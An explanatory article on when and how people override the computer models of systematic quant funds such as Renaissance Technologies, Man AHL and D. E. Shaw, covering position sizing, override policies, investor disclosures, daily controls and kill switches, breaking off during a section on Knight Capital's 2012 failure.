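# Human override and discretion in systematic quant funds

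## How a systematic fund trades and where people can step in

A systematic fund is an investment fund that uses rules run on a computer to choose trades and set their size. People write the rules, test them on past prices and then let them run. In a discretionary fund, a person makes the final decision on each trade. Discretion here means the freedom to make or change an investment decision by judgment. The best-known systematic funds are hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy investors. These funds can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices as well as rising ones.

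"Quant", short for quantitative, is a looser term than "systematic". Research Affiliates, an American investment firm, described an attempt to sort thousands of hedge funds into systematic and discretionary by the wording of their own descriptions. "Algorithmic" was a sensible marker of a systematic fund, but "quant" was, if anything, associated with discretionary funds, whose managers also use databases and models but make the final trading decision themselves.

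An override is a human decision that makes the fund hold or trade something other than what its model calls for. The usual argument for letting the rules run is discipline. A program feels no regret, so it does not keep a losing position in the hope of a recovery. The usual argument against is that rules fitted to past markets cannot adapt when markets change, a weakness that Research Affiliates concedes even though it sells rule-based strategies. Overriding gives up some discipline for some flexibility, and firms publish little that would let an outsider judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

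### Three firms

Much of the public evidence concerns Renaissance Technologies, Man AHL and D. E. Shaw.

The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies in 1982. The firm runs the Medallion fund, which is open almost only to its own staff, and other funds for outside investors. FINTRX's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*, a 2026 directory listing, gives assets of $96.4 billion. Renaissance's *Form ADV* (2020), a disclosure that US regulators require, describes only quantitative strategies and "automated trading systems", so by the firm's own account the whole business is systematic.

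Man AHL began in 1987 as a trend follower. It bought what had been rising and sold what had been falling, usually through futures, which are contracts to trade something at a later date at a price agreed today. In June 2026 its parent, the London-listed Man Group, merged it with Numeric, a sister business that uses models to pick stocks. Hedgeweek's *AI and talent war big factors in Man Group’s quant revamp*, citing Business Insider, put the combined business, Man Systematic, at $156 billion. All of that is systematic, compared with about 62% of the parent's total at the end of 2025, based on the $140 billion out of $227.6 billion that Man Group (2026) reported.

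D. E. Shaw, launched in 1988, runs strategies that range from systematic to discretionary, according to its *What We Do*. The same source reports more than $115 billion in investment and committed capital as of September 1, 2026, but gives no figure for either kind of strategy. An older list in the firm's *Investment Approach* included model-driven trading in shares and futures as well as distressed debt, energy and catastrophe risk. A story about a D. E. Shaw trader overruling a computer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which strategy it concerns.

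Some of these labels and figures can mislead. Renaissance also stated in its 2020 form that it manages all its assets "on a discretionary basis", a legal term meaning that the firm may trade without asking the client first. It has nothing to do with people second-guessing the models. The asset totals in such filings also count holdings bought with borrowed money, so the investors' own stake is smaller. The $156 billion figure for Man AHL covers the merged business; *Man AHL*, from the firm's Australian distributor GSFM, gave $60.3 billion for AHL alone in March 2024. Man Group's total has also changed, reaching $270.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group assets hit record $270.9bn as hedge fund inflows accelerate*.

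### One trade, from data to order

A trend-following fund that trades copper futures, for example, starts with data, mostly prices, though it may also collect information with no obvious link to copper. Staff have to clean the data because a program will treat a mistyped price like any other. Renaissance spent heavily on this work, according to a 2016 profile in Fin24. The profile drew on more than two dozen interviews with people who knew, had worked with or had competed against the firm's staff. Renaissance's owners and executives declined to comment, so the profile relies on outsiders and some former insiders.

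A model uses the data to compute a forecast, also called a signal, of how a price will move. A trend follower's forecast for copper may be little more than a measure of how far and how steadily its price has risen. Single forecasts are weak. Peter Brown, then joint head of Renaissance, told a conference in 2013 that the French stock market was less likely to rise when Paris was cloudy, and that the pattern held only slightly more than half the time. He argued that strong, obvious signals would have vanished long ago as other traders exploited them.

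A signal like that can be worth trading if the fund makes enough bets. Suppose a forecast is right 51% of the time, and each bet wins or loses the same stake. The average gain is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 of a stake per bet, while the standard deviation, the typical distance of a result from the average, is about one stake. Over 100 independent bets, the expected gain is 2 stakes and the standard deviation is 10, so the result depends mostly on luck. Over 10,000 bets, the expected gain is 200 stakes and the standard deviation is only 100. If the fund makes those 10,000 bets in one year, its Sharpe ratio (the average yearly return above cash, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns) is 2, ignoring trading costs and interest. Real bets are never fully independent, which makes the true ratio lower. Because a model of this kind is wrong on nearly half its trades even when it is working perfectly,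 someone deciding whether to intervene learns almost nothing about the model from one trade that looks foolish.

Portfolio construction turns the forecasts into a list of desired positions. All the positions a fund or strategy holds at one time are called its book. Copper and aluminum tend to move together, so large holdings in both are closer to one double bet than to two separate ones, and the program has to allow for that. Man-AHL Diversified I's *Form 10-K* for 2020, the annual report of a US fund that follows AHL's main program, lists the factors used in this step: correlation between markets, expected returns, trading costs and how easily each market absorbs an order. The program covered about 250 markets, with signals on horizons from within a day to several months. AHL called the investment decisions "entirely driven by mathematical models", but also wrote that it reviewed portfolios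 regularly and adjusted them "when necessary". This wording doesn't specify whether a person or a program makes the adjustments.

The next step is risk scaling. Volatility, the yearly standard deviation of an instrument's returns, measures how widely its price swings. Volatility scaling automatically shrinks positions when volatility rises and enlarges them when it falls. Man-AHL Diversified I uses such a process to adjust exposure in real time as each market's volatility changes.

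Scaling often requires leverage, which means holding positions worth more than the fund's own capital by borrowing or using derivatives such as futures. A buyer of futures puts down only a deposit, called margin. With a 10% deposit, a 10% fall in the price wipes the deposit out. Leverage varies even within one firm. WhaleWisdom's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*, which summarizes a March 2025 filing, gives an average of about 2.5 to 1 for one of the firm's outside funds, whereas Fin24 reported four to five times capital for Medallion's share trading in 2016. At five times, a fund loses 20% of its capital when its holdings lose 4%. A drawdown is the fall in a fund's value from its highest point so far, so if the fund was at its peak before that loss, it is now in a 20% drawdown. Deleveraging means shrinking a leveraged book by selling holdings and buying back short positions (bets on a falling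 price).

The last step is execution, when the fund buys the copper futures. A large order pushes the price against the buyer, so programs split orders up and spread them out. Renaissance's researchers studied how their own trades moved markets and checked that the system's trades and profits were as intended, because a bad price or a glitch could disrupt the whole operation. Larger funds move prices more. Simons concluded early on that too much money destroys returns, and in 2016 the firm was holding Medallion to between $9 billion and $10 billion. Sometimes an order cannot go through at all, for instance when an exchange's daily limit on price moves has frozen a contract. A fund's positions can therefore differ from its model's targets even when nobody has overridden the model.

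### The size of a position

A simple sizing rule puts the forecast and the risk scaling into one line:

position = capital × (target volatility ÷ instrument volatility) × forecast strength

Suppose the fund has $100 million in capital and targets volatility of 10% a year. Copper's annual volatility is 20%. The fund's forecast for copper's price runs from −1 (strongest expectation of a fall) to +1 (strongest expectation of a rise), and today it is 0.5. The fund therefore holds $100 million × (10/20) × 0.5 = $25 million of copper.

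If copper's volatility doubles to 40% and the forecast stays the same, the same formula gives 100 × (10/40) × 0.5 = $12.5 million, and the program sells half the holding without anyone making a decision that day. The risk stays constant, because a $25 million position with 20% volatility and a $12.5 million position with 40% volatility both have a yearly standard deviation of $5 million. When volatility is low, the rule can produce leverage. For a bond future with 5% volatility and a forecast of 1, it gives 100 × (10/5) × 1 = $200 million, twice the fund's capital.

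A real fund trades many instruments, and each gets only part of the target. Two positions with a standard deviation of $5 million each have a combined standard deviation of about $7.1 million if they move independently and $10 million if they are perfectly correlated. The fund estimates these correlations, and the volatility in the formula, from past data. People chose the 10% target and how many days of prices go into each estimate, and in that sense a "decision by the model" applies their earlier choices to new data.

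### Five kinds of intervention

People can intervene at several points in this process. The table shows how each kind of intervention affects the $25 million copper position, assuming volatility is back at 20%.

| Intervention | Stage it touches | Effect on the copper position |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a trade or an instrument | Portfolio construction or execution | No copper, or whatever the fund held before the block |
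| Cutting the whole book's risk by half | Risk scaling | $12.5 million, with every other position halved too |
| Stopping the software | Execution | Frozen at $25 million, whatever the forecast does next |
| Changing or retiring a model | Forecast | $12.5 million if the new model gives 0.25 in place of 0.5 |
| Moving half the capital to another model | Portfolio construction, through the capital each model receives | $12.5 million |

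The effect of a block depends on its timing. If someone bars copper before portfolio construction, the program can spread the risk over other metals. If a trader refuses the copper order at the end, the other positions, including any meant to offset the copper, keep sizes that were set on the assumption that the fund would hold it.

Cutting the whole book reduces every position by the same proportion, so it doesn't depend on a view about any one market, such as copper. It is also the intervention that can move markets most, because a large leveraged fund has to sell many positions at once, perhaps while other funds are doing the same.

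A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more, but it leaves the fund's existing positions in place. The fund still owns its $25 million of copper, and volatility scaling has stopped, so if the market becomes more volatile, the position stays the same size and its risk grows. Somebody then has to decide whether to trade by hand.

Firms often call changing a model research and moving capital between models allocation, rather than override, and there are decent reasons for this. A researcher who alters a forecast does not intervene in individual orders. The change applies to all future trades and normally follows tests on past data. Making such changes is also the research staff's job. AHL told investors in its US fund that its specialists "continually seek to extend the range and versatility" of its techniques. A fund that never changed its models would be running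 a fixed rule in a changing market, which Research Affiliates calls "a recipe for failure". A fund also has to divide its capital among its models. At D. E. Shaw, a Risk Committee of executive committee members, the chief risk officer and other managing directors manages how much each strategy gets.

Yet the copper position falls to $12.5 million whether a manager halves the risk of the book, a researcher swaps the model, or a committee moves capital elsewhere. In all three cases, a person's decision has replaced the number that the existing model produced. This matters when reading firms' own policy statements, because a firm that counts only blocked trades and emergency risk cuts could truthfully say it had overridden nothing in a month when its committee took half the capital away from a losing model.

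If every improvement to a model counts as an override, then every systematic fund overrides constantly and the word stops being useful. A better dividing line is probably whether the firm fixed the procedure beforehand. By that test, a written rule that shifts capital each quarter according to past results is part of the model, while a decision to cut trend following at a meeting called after a terrible week is discretion, even if the people there are highly trained and use data. Many cases fall in between, including decisions about how much weight to give a new signal and whether to keep an old one. Simons described asking whether each new idea was really new or already embedded in the system, after which the team worked out how much weight to give it. Fin24 also reported that Renaissance usually kept signals that had stopped working, because they sometimes started working again and because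 removing one could have unintended effects.

Whether a firm calls a change an override or research also affects what it can learn afterwards. The natural way to check an override is to keep a shadow portfolio, which records what the fund would have earned if people had left the model alone. This is fairly simple for a blocked copper trade, because the model's order is on file. For a retired model, someone has to keep running the old program on live data for months after the firm has lost confidence in it, and a firm that regards the change as ordinary research has little reason to do so.

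## Who may override the model, and what the firms say about it

An override made during a bad day depends a good deal on who is present. A firm can reduce that dependence by settling in advance who decides, what has to happen first, which way positions may move, how many people must agree, when the change expires and what is recorded.

### Writing the rule

It matters who can override the model because firms pay traders, researchers and risk managers for different things. A trader sees a strange order before anyone else, but a working model is wrong on nearly half its trades, so a strange order is little proof that the model is broken. The researcher who built the model knows its weak points but may be too attached to it. A risk manager tends to be too cautious. Peter Brown, Renaissance's chief executive, said in the Goldman Sachs podcast interview *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies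 CEO Peter Brown* (2023) that the head of risk control always wants to cut back, because the job is to avoid losses and not to make money.

Brown also described a mistake he made in March 2000, when he and a colleague ran Renaissance's share trading and the firm had large positions in internet stocks. The head of risk control told Brown that the size of the positions was worrying, and Brown replied that the computer knew what it was doing. The dot-com bubble then burst, and the firm took big losses on three successive days. Brown told Simons that he had failed to appreciate the risk and offered to resign, but Simons refused his resignation. In Brown's account, the person responsible for profits could dismiss the risk manager's warning. To prevent this, a firm can let the head of risk cut positions, up to a fixed amount, without the trading head's consent.

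The trigger for an override can be a number, such as a 5% loss in one day, or a judgment that something is wrong. Anyone can check afterward whether a numerical trigger was met, but a firm that can set the number in advance can usually program the response too, which makes the response part of the model. A judgment can cover events that no one foresaw, but people can also use it to justify acting on ordinary nervousness. A workable compromise is to require a meeting when the number is reached and let the people there decide, so that no individual has to raise the alarm first.

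Many firms would be comfortable with a rule that lets people reduce risk but never add to it. Such a rule has to limit the risk of the whole book rather than the size of single positions, because cutting one position can raise the total risk. Suppose a fund owns $25 million of copper and is short $25 million of aluminum, each with 20% volatility, and the two metals have a correlation of 0.8. Each position alone has a yearly standard deviation of $5 million, but they largely offset each other, so the pair has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5² − 2 × 0.8 × 5 × 5) = √10, or about $3.2 million. Selling the copper would leave only the aluminum short and raise the standard deviation to $5 million. Measuring the risk of the whole book relies on the model's own estimate of the correlation, which may be what the person distrusts. Shrinking every position by the same proportion avoids this problem because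 it reduces risk whatever the correlation is.

Requiring more people to agree makes an unnecessary cut less likely but increases the chance of missing a needed one. Suppose three people judge independently. Each has a 20% chance of favoring a cut on a frightening day when none is needed, and a 70% chance on a day when one is needed.

| Votes required | Chance of a needless cut | Chance of a needed cut |
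|---|---|---|
| One of three | 49% | 97% |
| Two of three | 10% | 78% |
| All three | 1% | 34% |

Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all needless cuts but also blocks about two-thirds of the needed ones. Real committees do worse than the middle row because members watching the same falling prices do not judge independently. Rank also matters. Brown said he was outnumbered three to one when Renaissance decided to cut in August 2007, but the three included Simons, who could presumably have decided alone. A firm can also set different thresholds for different actions, such as letting one person stop the software but requiring several to agree to restart it.

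Expiry dates on overrides deserve more attention than they get. A fund that expects to earn 10% a year gives up half of 10%/12, or about 0.42% of capital, if it halves its book for a month. If the full book would have lost 10% that month, the cut saves 5%. Ignoring trading costs, the cut breaks even when the probability of such a loss, p, satisfies 5p = 0.42(1 − p), which makes p about 8%, or one in 13. If nobody reverses the cut for a year, though, the fund gives up 5%, as much as the cut would have saved in the bad month. Restoring the full book is unattractive because whoever does it will look foolish if the market falls the next day. With an expiry date, the model's positions return unless somebody makes the case for the cut again.

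The firm should write the record of an override before anyone knows the result, because people will later want to improve it, especially the reason. The record needs the model's order, the position the fund took instead, the reason, the names of those who agreed and the expiry date. Rejected requests are also worth recording. Without them, the firm can compare its overrides with the shadow portfolio, but it can't tell whether its procedure approves the right requests.

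### Three policies

The strictest policy is never to override the model. The best argument for it is that researchers test a model by running it on past prices, which shows what its rules would have earned with nobody interfering. Once people step in by judgment, the fund is trading a strategy that nobody has tested, and nobody can find out what the same people would have done on each day of 2008. Brown gave Goldman Sachs a more modest reason, which is that Renaissance's staff know how to build large mathematical models but know no economics and have no special insight into markets. If that is true of a firm, its staff have little to add to a model's forecast.

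One argument against a no-override policy is that a model estimates risk from past data, so it gives no weight to a danger that has never appeared in the data. A leveraged fund may also be unable to keep to the policy. When losses eat into its margin, its brokers demand more cash, and if it has none, it has to sell whatever its model recommends. A fund that borrows as much as it can therefore leaves the decision to override to its lenders. Brown said that the lesson of August 2007 was to keep enough in reserve to hang on. To do that, a fund has to borrow less than it could in ordinary years, and it earns less as a result.

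A second policy lets people only reduce risk. Someone may see that a situation has become dangerous without knowing which way prices will go, and cutting every position by the same proportion doesn't require knowing that. A mistaken cut loses at most the profit forgone plus the cost of trading out and back in. In the example above, the person needed to be right only one time in 13.

That bar is low only if the model is fairly ordinary, because cutting a better model's positions gives up more return. For a fund that expects 40% a year, halving the book for a month gives up about 1.7%, and the break-even probability rises from 8% to 25%. People are also most inclined to cut after losses, when volatility scaling has usually reduced positions already. If scaling has halved the copper position and a nervous committee then halves the book, a quarter of the original position remains, though the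 committee may think of this as a 50% cut. A reduction-only rule also forbids adding to positions when forecasts are unusually strong, which may be when forced sellers have made prices attractive.

The third policy allows an override when a person has information that the model lacks. A trend follower's program, for example, takes in the price of copper but not the news that a government has just seized a mine. The policy imposes some discipline because the person must name a fact that colleagues can check. Unlike the second policy, it could also permit a larger position.

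A model built on prices lacks nearly every fact about the world, so the condition excludes very little. Profit depends on whether the price already reflects the fact. News on every trader's screen has probably moved the price before the committee finishes meeting. After that, the committee can gain from the news only by understanding its consequences better than other investors do. That is ordinary discretionary investing, and a firm that hires mathematicians because they have no background in finance has no obvious reason to expect to be good at it.

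A narrower kind of override is easier to defend. The firm uses the fact the model lacks only to conclude that the model's risk estimate is out of date, and responds only by reducing risk for a limited time. It gives up any chance of profiting from the news, but its people have to be right about much less.

### Renaissance: from "never" to "on occasion"

Jim Simons said that Renaissance never overrides the computer. In 2023, Brown listed "no interference" with its trading systems as one of the firm's five principles, but said that on a few rare occasions the firm cuts back in response to world events because it thinks the model does not properly account for the risk. This is the second policy, under which people may only reduce risk and use their judgment to decide when.

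In its 2020 regulatory brochure, Renaissance Technologies described broader grounds for intervention than Brown did. The firm wrote that it "on occasion intervenes" in its trading systems. It may do so in rare circumstances when it believes risk is "substantially higher than that perceived by the trading models", which is the ground Brown gave. Staff may also correct or update the data or the system's "operational parameters", and they may intervene over regulatory matters. The firm may also intervene because of other "exceptional or compelling circumstances".

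The last of these grounds is worded without limits, so Renaissance could use it to add to a position as well as cut one. The ground that covers parameters is probably meant for routine maintenance, but it's hard to say where maintenance ends. For example, the volatility target in the sizing rule described earlier is a parameter, and changing it from 10% to 5% halves every position. The brochure also doesn't specify who decides, how many must agree or when an intervention ends. It is dated March 30, 2020, during the market turmoil caused by the coronavirus, but the date alone doesn't show that Renaissance was intervening at the time.

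Some of the brochure's reasons for departing from a model don't depend on a view of the market. Several European regulators had just restricted short selling, for example, which could stop a fund from carrying out its strategy. Renaissance also warned that a fund might cap or shrink certain holdings to avoid having to reveal confidential information under disclosure rules. The firm periodically checks whether trading by Medallion, the staff's own fund, materially harms its other funds. If so, the firm will try to correct the problem by adjusting trading in Medallion, the other funds, or both, even though this may cost a fund money. An outside investor might care more about that kind of intervention than about a rare cut in a crisis, because it requires the firm to weigh its employees' returns against its clients'.

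The three accounts can be partly reconciled. "Never override" may have meant that nobody at Renaissance second-guesses a forecast, for example by refusing to buy a stock that looks expensive. Halving the whole book leaves every forecast unchanged, but it is still an override because it rejects the estimate of risk. Brown also describes an override prompted by bad data and a disorderly market. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, Renaissance briefly stopped trading after seeing trades at absurd prices and long delays in its price feeds.

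Other human decisions fall outside the model. Brown told Goldman Sachs that in the fall of 2008, two senior executives of a firm that held some of Renaissance's margin came to assure Renaissance that its money was safe. Brown was inclined to believe them. Simons concluded that they would not have asked for the meeting unless they were in real trouble, and Renaissance took its money out shortly before the firm disappeared. The decision involved no forecast, and a strict no-override policy would not have covered it, but it may have mattered more than many decisions that such a policy does cover.

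Each account is slanted. Simons and Brown had a reputation for scientific detachment to maintain. Brown's interviewer headed the Goldman Sachs business that serves systematic funds, and did not ask him how often "rare" overrides happened. A brochure protects the firm from complaints, so its lawyers have reason to reserve every power it might want. The true frequency of overrides probably lies in the wide range between what the interview suggests and what the brochure would allow.

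### D. E. Shaw: overruling as a strength

D. E. Shaw's executives gave nearly the opposite account. The Financial Times (2019) interviewed them and reported that they frequently use common sense to overrule their algorithms, in an industry that can regard such tinkering as a weakness. The word "frequently" is the newspaper's paraphrase, and no count supports it. In the two clear examples, the firm cut its Russian shares after the annexation of Crimea and its bets on Volkswagen after the carmaker's emissions scandal. Both cuts fit the narrow version of the third policy, in which people use news only to reduce risk. It is unclear whether D. E. Shaw also lets its people add to a model's positions.

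It is just as unclear how much of the firm the statement covers. In 2019 D. E. Shaw managed about $50 billion, roughly half of it in quantitative strategies and the rest in discretionary or mixed funds. Some of the quantitative strategies were so fast or complex that people could barely follow them. A person cannot sensibly reject individual trades in such a strategy, so overruling it would presumably mean reducing its exposure or turning it off.

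Elsewhere in the firm, people and models share the decision by design. The Financial Times gave the example of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, and Naspers, the South African holding company that then owned nearly a third of it. Their share prices normally move together, and a wide gap between them can be an opportunity. A model can estimate the best moment to act, but the executives thought it worked best alongside a fund manager's discretion. A manager who declines the trade is arguably not overriding the model, because the strategy never gave it the final decision. Some of what a reporter hears as "overruling the algorithm" may be this kind of shared decision.

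No evidence links the Russian or the Volkswagen decision to the committee of five that ran D. E. Shaw from day to day, though that committee would be a natural place to settle overrides. A portfolio manager or a risk officer could have made either decision.

D. E. Shaw also had a different incentive from Renaissance. Traditional fund managers were then rushing to hire data scientists and combine human judgment with models, and they hoped to copy D. E. Shaw, so its executives had good reason to present common sense as part of their edge. The firm later distributed a reprint of the article, with a notice that it does not endorse its information or beliefs. Two Sigma, a large quantitative rival founded by former D. E. Shaw executives, had rejected the mixed approach for choosing investments, but that doesn't settle whether anyone there may cut a model's positions in an emergency.

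### Man AHL: a promise that disappeared

Man AHL gave the clearest statement that it did not override its model. In its annual report for 2013, Man-AHL Diversified I told investors that signals always came from the system and that its adviser "does not engage in discretionary trading during drawdowns or at other times".

By its report for 2020, Man-AHL Diversified I had dropped the sentence from its description of the strategy, and the report for 2025 does not restore it. The claim that mathematical models entirely drive investment decisions appears in all three reports. According to the report for 2020, another Man Group company, AHL Partners, took over as adviser in June 2014 with the same trading program and, in substance, the same staff. A lawyer's redraft is at least as likely an explanation for the deletion as a change of practice, but either way investors no longer have the explicit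 promise they had in 2013.

Its replacement is more limited. The fund now tells investors that its adviser relies on models and data "rather than granting trade-by-trade discretion" to its investment professionals. The adviser also has tools that let people intervene when a system malfunctions significantly. AHL Partners' *Part 2A of Form ADV* (2024), the adviser's regulatory brochure, has the same wording for the whole range of AHL programs. These passages on models and trading systems don't give anyone at AHL the right to overrule a working forecast because they disagree with it. The exception is for system malfunctions, so AHL's stated position is close to the first policy.

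A few general clauses in the brochure leave more room for discretion. One is a warning that "subjective decisions" by the manager may cause losses or missed profits, and another lets AHL make any investment it considers appropriate, subject to regulation and each client's guidelines. Advisers often include language this broad, and it is weak evidence that anyone at AHL overrides a signal, though it would make it harder for an investor to complain if someone did. AHL Partners also typically applies an exclusion list of controversial stocks or industries, which may relate to arms, nuclear weapons, tobacco or coal. The list keeps a model out of certain shares however good the forecast is, but people set it beforehand and for reasons other than expected profit.

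AHL's discretion lies mainly in choosing its models. AHL Partners may modify strategies without investors' consent, and it tells investors that they will neither approve nor be told about the addition, modification or removal of a model. It also warns that new strategies may not have been thoroughly tested in live trading before it commits the funds' money to them. The annual report for 2025 describes the same activity more favorably, saying that the team introduces refinements gradually, after extensive research and testing. Both statements can be true, because the report describes AHL's normal practice, which can go beyond the minimum it has committed to.

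A manager at AHL who distrusts a trend signal for copper has no stated right to cancel the order, but the firm has an explicit right to remove the model that produced it. Removing a model is a much larger decision than cancelling an order, and a promise not to use discretion on individual trades does not protect an investor if the firm removes a model hastily.

### What investors learn

Investors in these funds mostly consent to overrides in advance and are told little afterward. The summary sheet for the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, which Renaissance offers to outside investors, describes the fund's investment process as automated, while the exceptions for human intervention appear in the brochure that covers the fund. Regulators do not verify such brochures, as both firms state on the cover pages.

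Renaissance's investors take no part in management decisions, and the firm generally does not disclose its positions or trades to them. It offered better visibility to investors in certain series of its outside funds, with minimum investments of $50 million or $100 million depending on the fund. Even with a complete list of holdings, an investor could not identify an override without the model's targets for the same day. An outsider would learn far more from a yearly count of interventions, with the size of each and its result compared with the shadow portfolio's, than from a list of the circumstances in which the firm might act. Publishing that count would reveal little about the forecasts.

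Faults get even less disclosure than model changes. AHL calls errors and malfunctions in its models and data "System Events". The US fund stated in its 2025 report that a committee of senior staff oversees a review of any detected fault, which it had not stated in its 2020 report. After the review, the adviser may choose not to fix the fault. The adviser generally does not work out how much a fault might matter, and does not expect to tell the fund or its investors about it.

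Who pays for a mistake can also depend on how the adviser classifies it. Under the terms in Man-AHL Diversified I's 2025 report, the fund bears losses from System Events unless the adviser was negligent, breached its duties or did wrong deliberately. A "trade error" is a trade that the execution strategy did not require or intend. If the adviser causes one, the fund generally keeps any gain and the adviser covers any loss under its internal policies. But a System Event can also cause an unintended trade, so the same trade could fall into either category. A deliberate override that loses money would presumably fall into neither, and investors would bear the loss like any other trading loss. The general partner can change who pays for a trade error, but it belongs to the same group as the adviser, which the fund lists as a conflict of interest.

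## Daily checks and stopping a faulty system

On most days nobody at a systematic fund overrides the model. The staff spend their time checking that the system works, which is separate from judging its forecasts. Published accounts describe parts of this routine at Renaissance and Man AHL. The rest is general practice, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is a good guide to it. The regulation sets technical standards that investment firms trading by algorithm must meet, so it is only indirect evidence of what any particular fund does.

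### From the data to the risk meeting

Before the model runs, staff or their programs check the data for prices that are missing, out of date or absurd. If a copper price arrives with its decimal point one place too far left, a trend follower's program will treat it as a 90% crash and sell. A filter that holds back any price more than 10% away from the last one would catch the mistake. It would also hold back a real crash, so someone has to compare the price with a second source. At Renaissance, the documented examples are its spending on data cleaning and its pause during the 2010 flash crash, when price feeds lagged.

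Old data are harder to spot than absurd data because each price looks plausible. In October 2011 Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker (a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell), ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems. One of its desks was still using the test data when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on old data. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident.

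Next, the firm compares the proposed trades with its limits. The European Commission's standard requires automatic blocks on orders with out-of-range prices or unusually large sizes, and a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. Man AHL limits each position relative to the market's average daily trading volume, according to *Quant hedge fund of the year*, a Risk Awards 2018 article that relies heavily on an interview with Matthew Sargaison, then AHL's co-chief executive. If a copper contract traded $1 billion a day and the limit were 2%, a $25 million target position would shrink to $20 million. People chose the limit beforehand, so the reduction is part of the model rather than an override.

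Programs clear most orders, and people look only at the exceptions. The EU markets regulator ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes soft blocks from hard ones. A soft block warns the trader, who can dismiss it, ideally only through a deliberate step such as re-entering the order's details. A trader must not be able to lift a hard block or get around it by splitting the order. Under the European Commission's standard, a firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function verifies it and a designated person authorizes it. The permission covers only that trade.

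A person who grants an exception to a check lets the model's order through. This is the opposite of an override but needs as much care, which is difficult when warnings are frequent. If a fund sends 5,000 orders a day and flags 1% of them, its staff have 50 cases to examine, nearly all harmless, and after a few weeks they will probably dismiss them by habit. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control is triggered and to use the counts when they revise the limits.

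Staff in Man AHL's London office could watch on a screen as trades went out by three routes: the firm's own execution programs, programs supplied by dealers, and its human trading desk. According to *Quant hedge fund of the year*, a machine-learning program estimated the probability that each route was the best and divided the orders in those proportions. A trader on the desk therefore had some discretion over how to buy copper but none over whether the fund should own it. Sargaison thought the routing program might matter as much to clients as any of AHL's trading systems, but that it was too early to measure the savings.

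Renaissance also has a trading desk. Brown told Goldman Sachs that when the firm sent its staff home during the Covid pandemic, a skeleton crew stayed on Long Island to keep the computer running and man the desk. He did not explain what the people on the desk are allowed to decide.

After trading, the firm reconciles its records by comparing the trades the model generated, the positions in the fund's own records and the positions recorded by its brokers and exchanges. The European Commission's standard requires firms to do this in real time wherever the other parties supply their figures in real time. At Renaissance, the group that Brown and his colleague Robert Mercer brought from IBM was responsible for the check that trades and profits were as intended, according to Fin24. Brown told Goldman Sachs that Renaissance later replicated the margin calculations of the firms it trades with. If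 a broker asks for more margin than Renaissance calculates, one of the two may have recorded a position incorrectly.

Funds generally hold a regular risk meeting where senior staff review the largest exposures, the losses and the exceptions. The Tuesday meeting at Renaissance that Fin24 described was for research ideas. Staff report urgent news without waiting for a meeting. On the third day of Renaissance's losses in March 2000, the head of production called Brown out of a room where he was sitting with Simons and told him that the firm was down by a large amount again.

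### A fault or an ordinary loss

Brown had worked through the two previous nights trying to understand what was going on. After a loss like that, someone has to establish whether the system malfunctioned or did its job and made losing bets. It helps to split the profit or loss on each position into parts:

profit = target position × price change + (actual position − target position) × price change − trading costs

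Suppose a model's target position is $25 million of copper and the price falls 2%. A position of that size loses $500,000. If the fund has lost $800,000 and the broker's records show $40 million of copper, the extra $15 million accounts for the other $300,000. Staff then have to find out whether a software fault, a delayed order or an unrecorded override caused the excess. If copper had risen 2%, the same excess would have earned $300,000, and a firm that investigates only its losses would have missed it.

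This calculation assumes that the target is correct. If the fault is in the program that computes the target, the actual and target positions agree and the whole loss looks like bad luck. Finding such a fault from returns alone is very slow. If a fund has 10% annual volatility and a fault costs it 5% a year, then after n years the fault has cost 5n percent, while the standard deviation of the fund's cumulative return is 10√n percent. The cost reaches two standard deviations when 5n = 20√n, which is after 16 years. To find the fault sooner, the firm has to compute the targets a second time, independently, and compare the results.

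When Brown arrived at Renaissance in 1993, its share-trading simulator, which tested the strategy on past prices, made money, but the live trading system consistently lost money. At one point Brown had an improvement to the simulator, and his colleagues were going to code it into the trading system. When he asked how they would make sure the two programs produced the same answers, they said they would read the code very carefully. Brown told Goldman Sachs that he then realized what the problem was, because nobody can verify a program's answers just by reading its code.

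Reading the code is an unreliable way to find a fault, partly because a line can be correct by itself and wrong in combination with another. If one routine gives a return as 5, meaning 5%, and another expects 0.05, neither contains a visible mistake. People also tend to see what the code is supposed to do. It is better to run the live system and the simulator on the same day's data and compare their outputs at each stage. The first stage where they differ is the place to look for the fault. If every order matches and the live system still loses money, the simulator's assumptions are probably wrong, for example about trading costs. The comparison will miss a mistake that both programs share.

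Brown did not identify the specific fault at Renaissance, and he is describing a problem that he solved. He and Mercer rewrote the entire equities system and took charge of share trading in about 1996. But Nick Patterson, who worked with them, told Fin24 that it took them four years to get the system working. By 2016 the equities group produced most of Medallion's profits.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

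A firm that suspects a malfunction can stop the system before it understands the cause. The European Commission's standard requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Without that information, it may have to cancel all its orders to be sure of stopping one faulty program.

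Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so stopping the system at the wrong moment can raise the fund's risk. If someone stops it after it has bought copper but before it has sold aluminum to offset the copper, the fund holds only the copper, which is riskier than the offsetting pair.

For this reason the standard also requires a policy on when to use the kill switch, and a backup way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut down without disrupting the market, and must test its arrangements every year. A fund might use a backup program or have a trader telephone brokers. Either way, people decide what the fund holds until the system restarts, so a fund whose staff have no experience of picking positions needs to decide in advance what they will do.

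### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight was a broker and market maker, not a fund, so it is a comparison case. It handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC traced its failure to an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed it had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

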